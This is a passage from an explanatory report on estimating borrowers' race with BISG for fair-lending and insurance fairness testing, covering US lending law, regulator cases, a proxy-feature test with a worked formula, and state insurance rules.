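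She gives no general verdict, because the answer depends on the case. Under the test, the lender probably has a weaker case for guessing ethnicity to measure the gap in approval rates than to correct it. A survey of 1,000 random borrowers can measure the gap to within about 10 percentage points, so the lender would struggle to justify guessing the ethnicity of all 10,000 just to measure it. Using guesses in training would be easier to justify if the lender could show that a survey had too few answers to train on and that methods with no group information had failed.

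Europe also lacks the data that BISG needs. Osoba and colleagues point out that the US has one official set of racial categories and publishes census tables that use it, whereas the relevant categories differ across Europe and may include religion, migration status or Roma descent. A 2024 revision to the US categories adds one for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it.

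### US lending law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans racial discrimination in US lending, but Regulation B, which implements it, generally bars lenders from asking about race for any credit except mortgages. For mortgages, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to collect it. Xin and colleagues say that BISG became a practical tool for fair-lending tests because of the ban on discrimination combined with the limits on collecting race.

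Regulation B has long had an exception for self-tests, in which a lender asks about race to check its own compliance and tells people they don't have to answer. A US lender that wanted to label 1,000 private records by race would need its survey to qualify for this exception.

The U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in its 2013 auto-lending case against Ally and in several more from 2014 to 2016. Critics questioned whether estimated race was reliable enough for cases with such large penalties, and Xin and colleagues cite studies that found errors in both directions.

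Federal policy has since moved away from such cases. In 2018 Congress voided the bureau's 2013 guidance on auto lending. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule produces worse outcomes for one group. In November 2025 the bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. A lender should check the current text of the regulation before planning a survey or relying on BISG.

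### Using group estimates in a decision

US law also recognizes disparate treatment, which *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) defines as using race, or a proxy for it, to make decisions. A lender that sets a different approval threshold for applicants it estimates to be in group B uses the estimate in the decision itself. Reweighting and training constraints use estimates only while the lender builds the model, so they are easier to defend under this definition, but they may still be unlawful.

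Ordinary features can cause the same problem if they reveal race. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, says that lenders often remove such features but have no agreed way to identify them. He proposes a test that looks for any range of a feature's values in which a group is unusually common. A feature fails if the group's share in some range reaches

r × π / (1 − π + r × π)

where π is the group's overall share of borrowers and r is the strength of evidence that the lender will tolerate. A value of r = 19 means that members of the group are 19 times as likely as non-members to have values in that range.

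With r = 19, the limit is 68% for group B, which makes up 10% of borrowers, and 99.4% for group A. A single limit of 95% for both groups would be unfair to B, because a feature would have to be 171 times as common in B as in A to fail, but only about twice as common in A as in B.

In the earlier example, 80% of B and 20% of A live north of the river, so living there is four times as common in B. B makes up 31% of northern borrowers, below the 68% limit, so the feature passes. If the lender chose r = 3, the limit would be 25% and the feature would fail. Sharma leaves the choice of r to the lender.

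If a feature fails, the lender can keep it and use the borrower's other features to adjust its values until they reveal less about the group. This adjustment needs group estimates only during training. BISG blurs the difference between ranges, so a feature that should fail may pass. Sharma therefore advises lowering the limit when the lender has only estimates.

### Insurance in Colorado and New York

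Insurance regulators in some states have accepted estimates of race more openly. Xin and colleagues cite New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 and Colorado's testing framework, still a draft when they wrote, for implementing a 2021 state law, SB21-169. They report that several of the new frameworks let insurers determine people's race or other protected status from data they already have, or infer it with accepted statistical methods.

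An accepted method for estimating race can still give the wrong answer, as it did for car insurance in North Carolina. Xin and colleagues therefore warn regulators against treating estimated race as a neutral substitute for actual race. An insurer that followed an approved method could wrongly pass or fail a fairness test.
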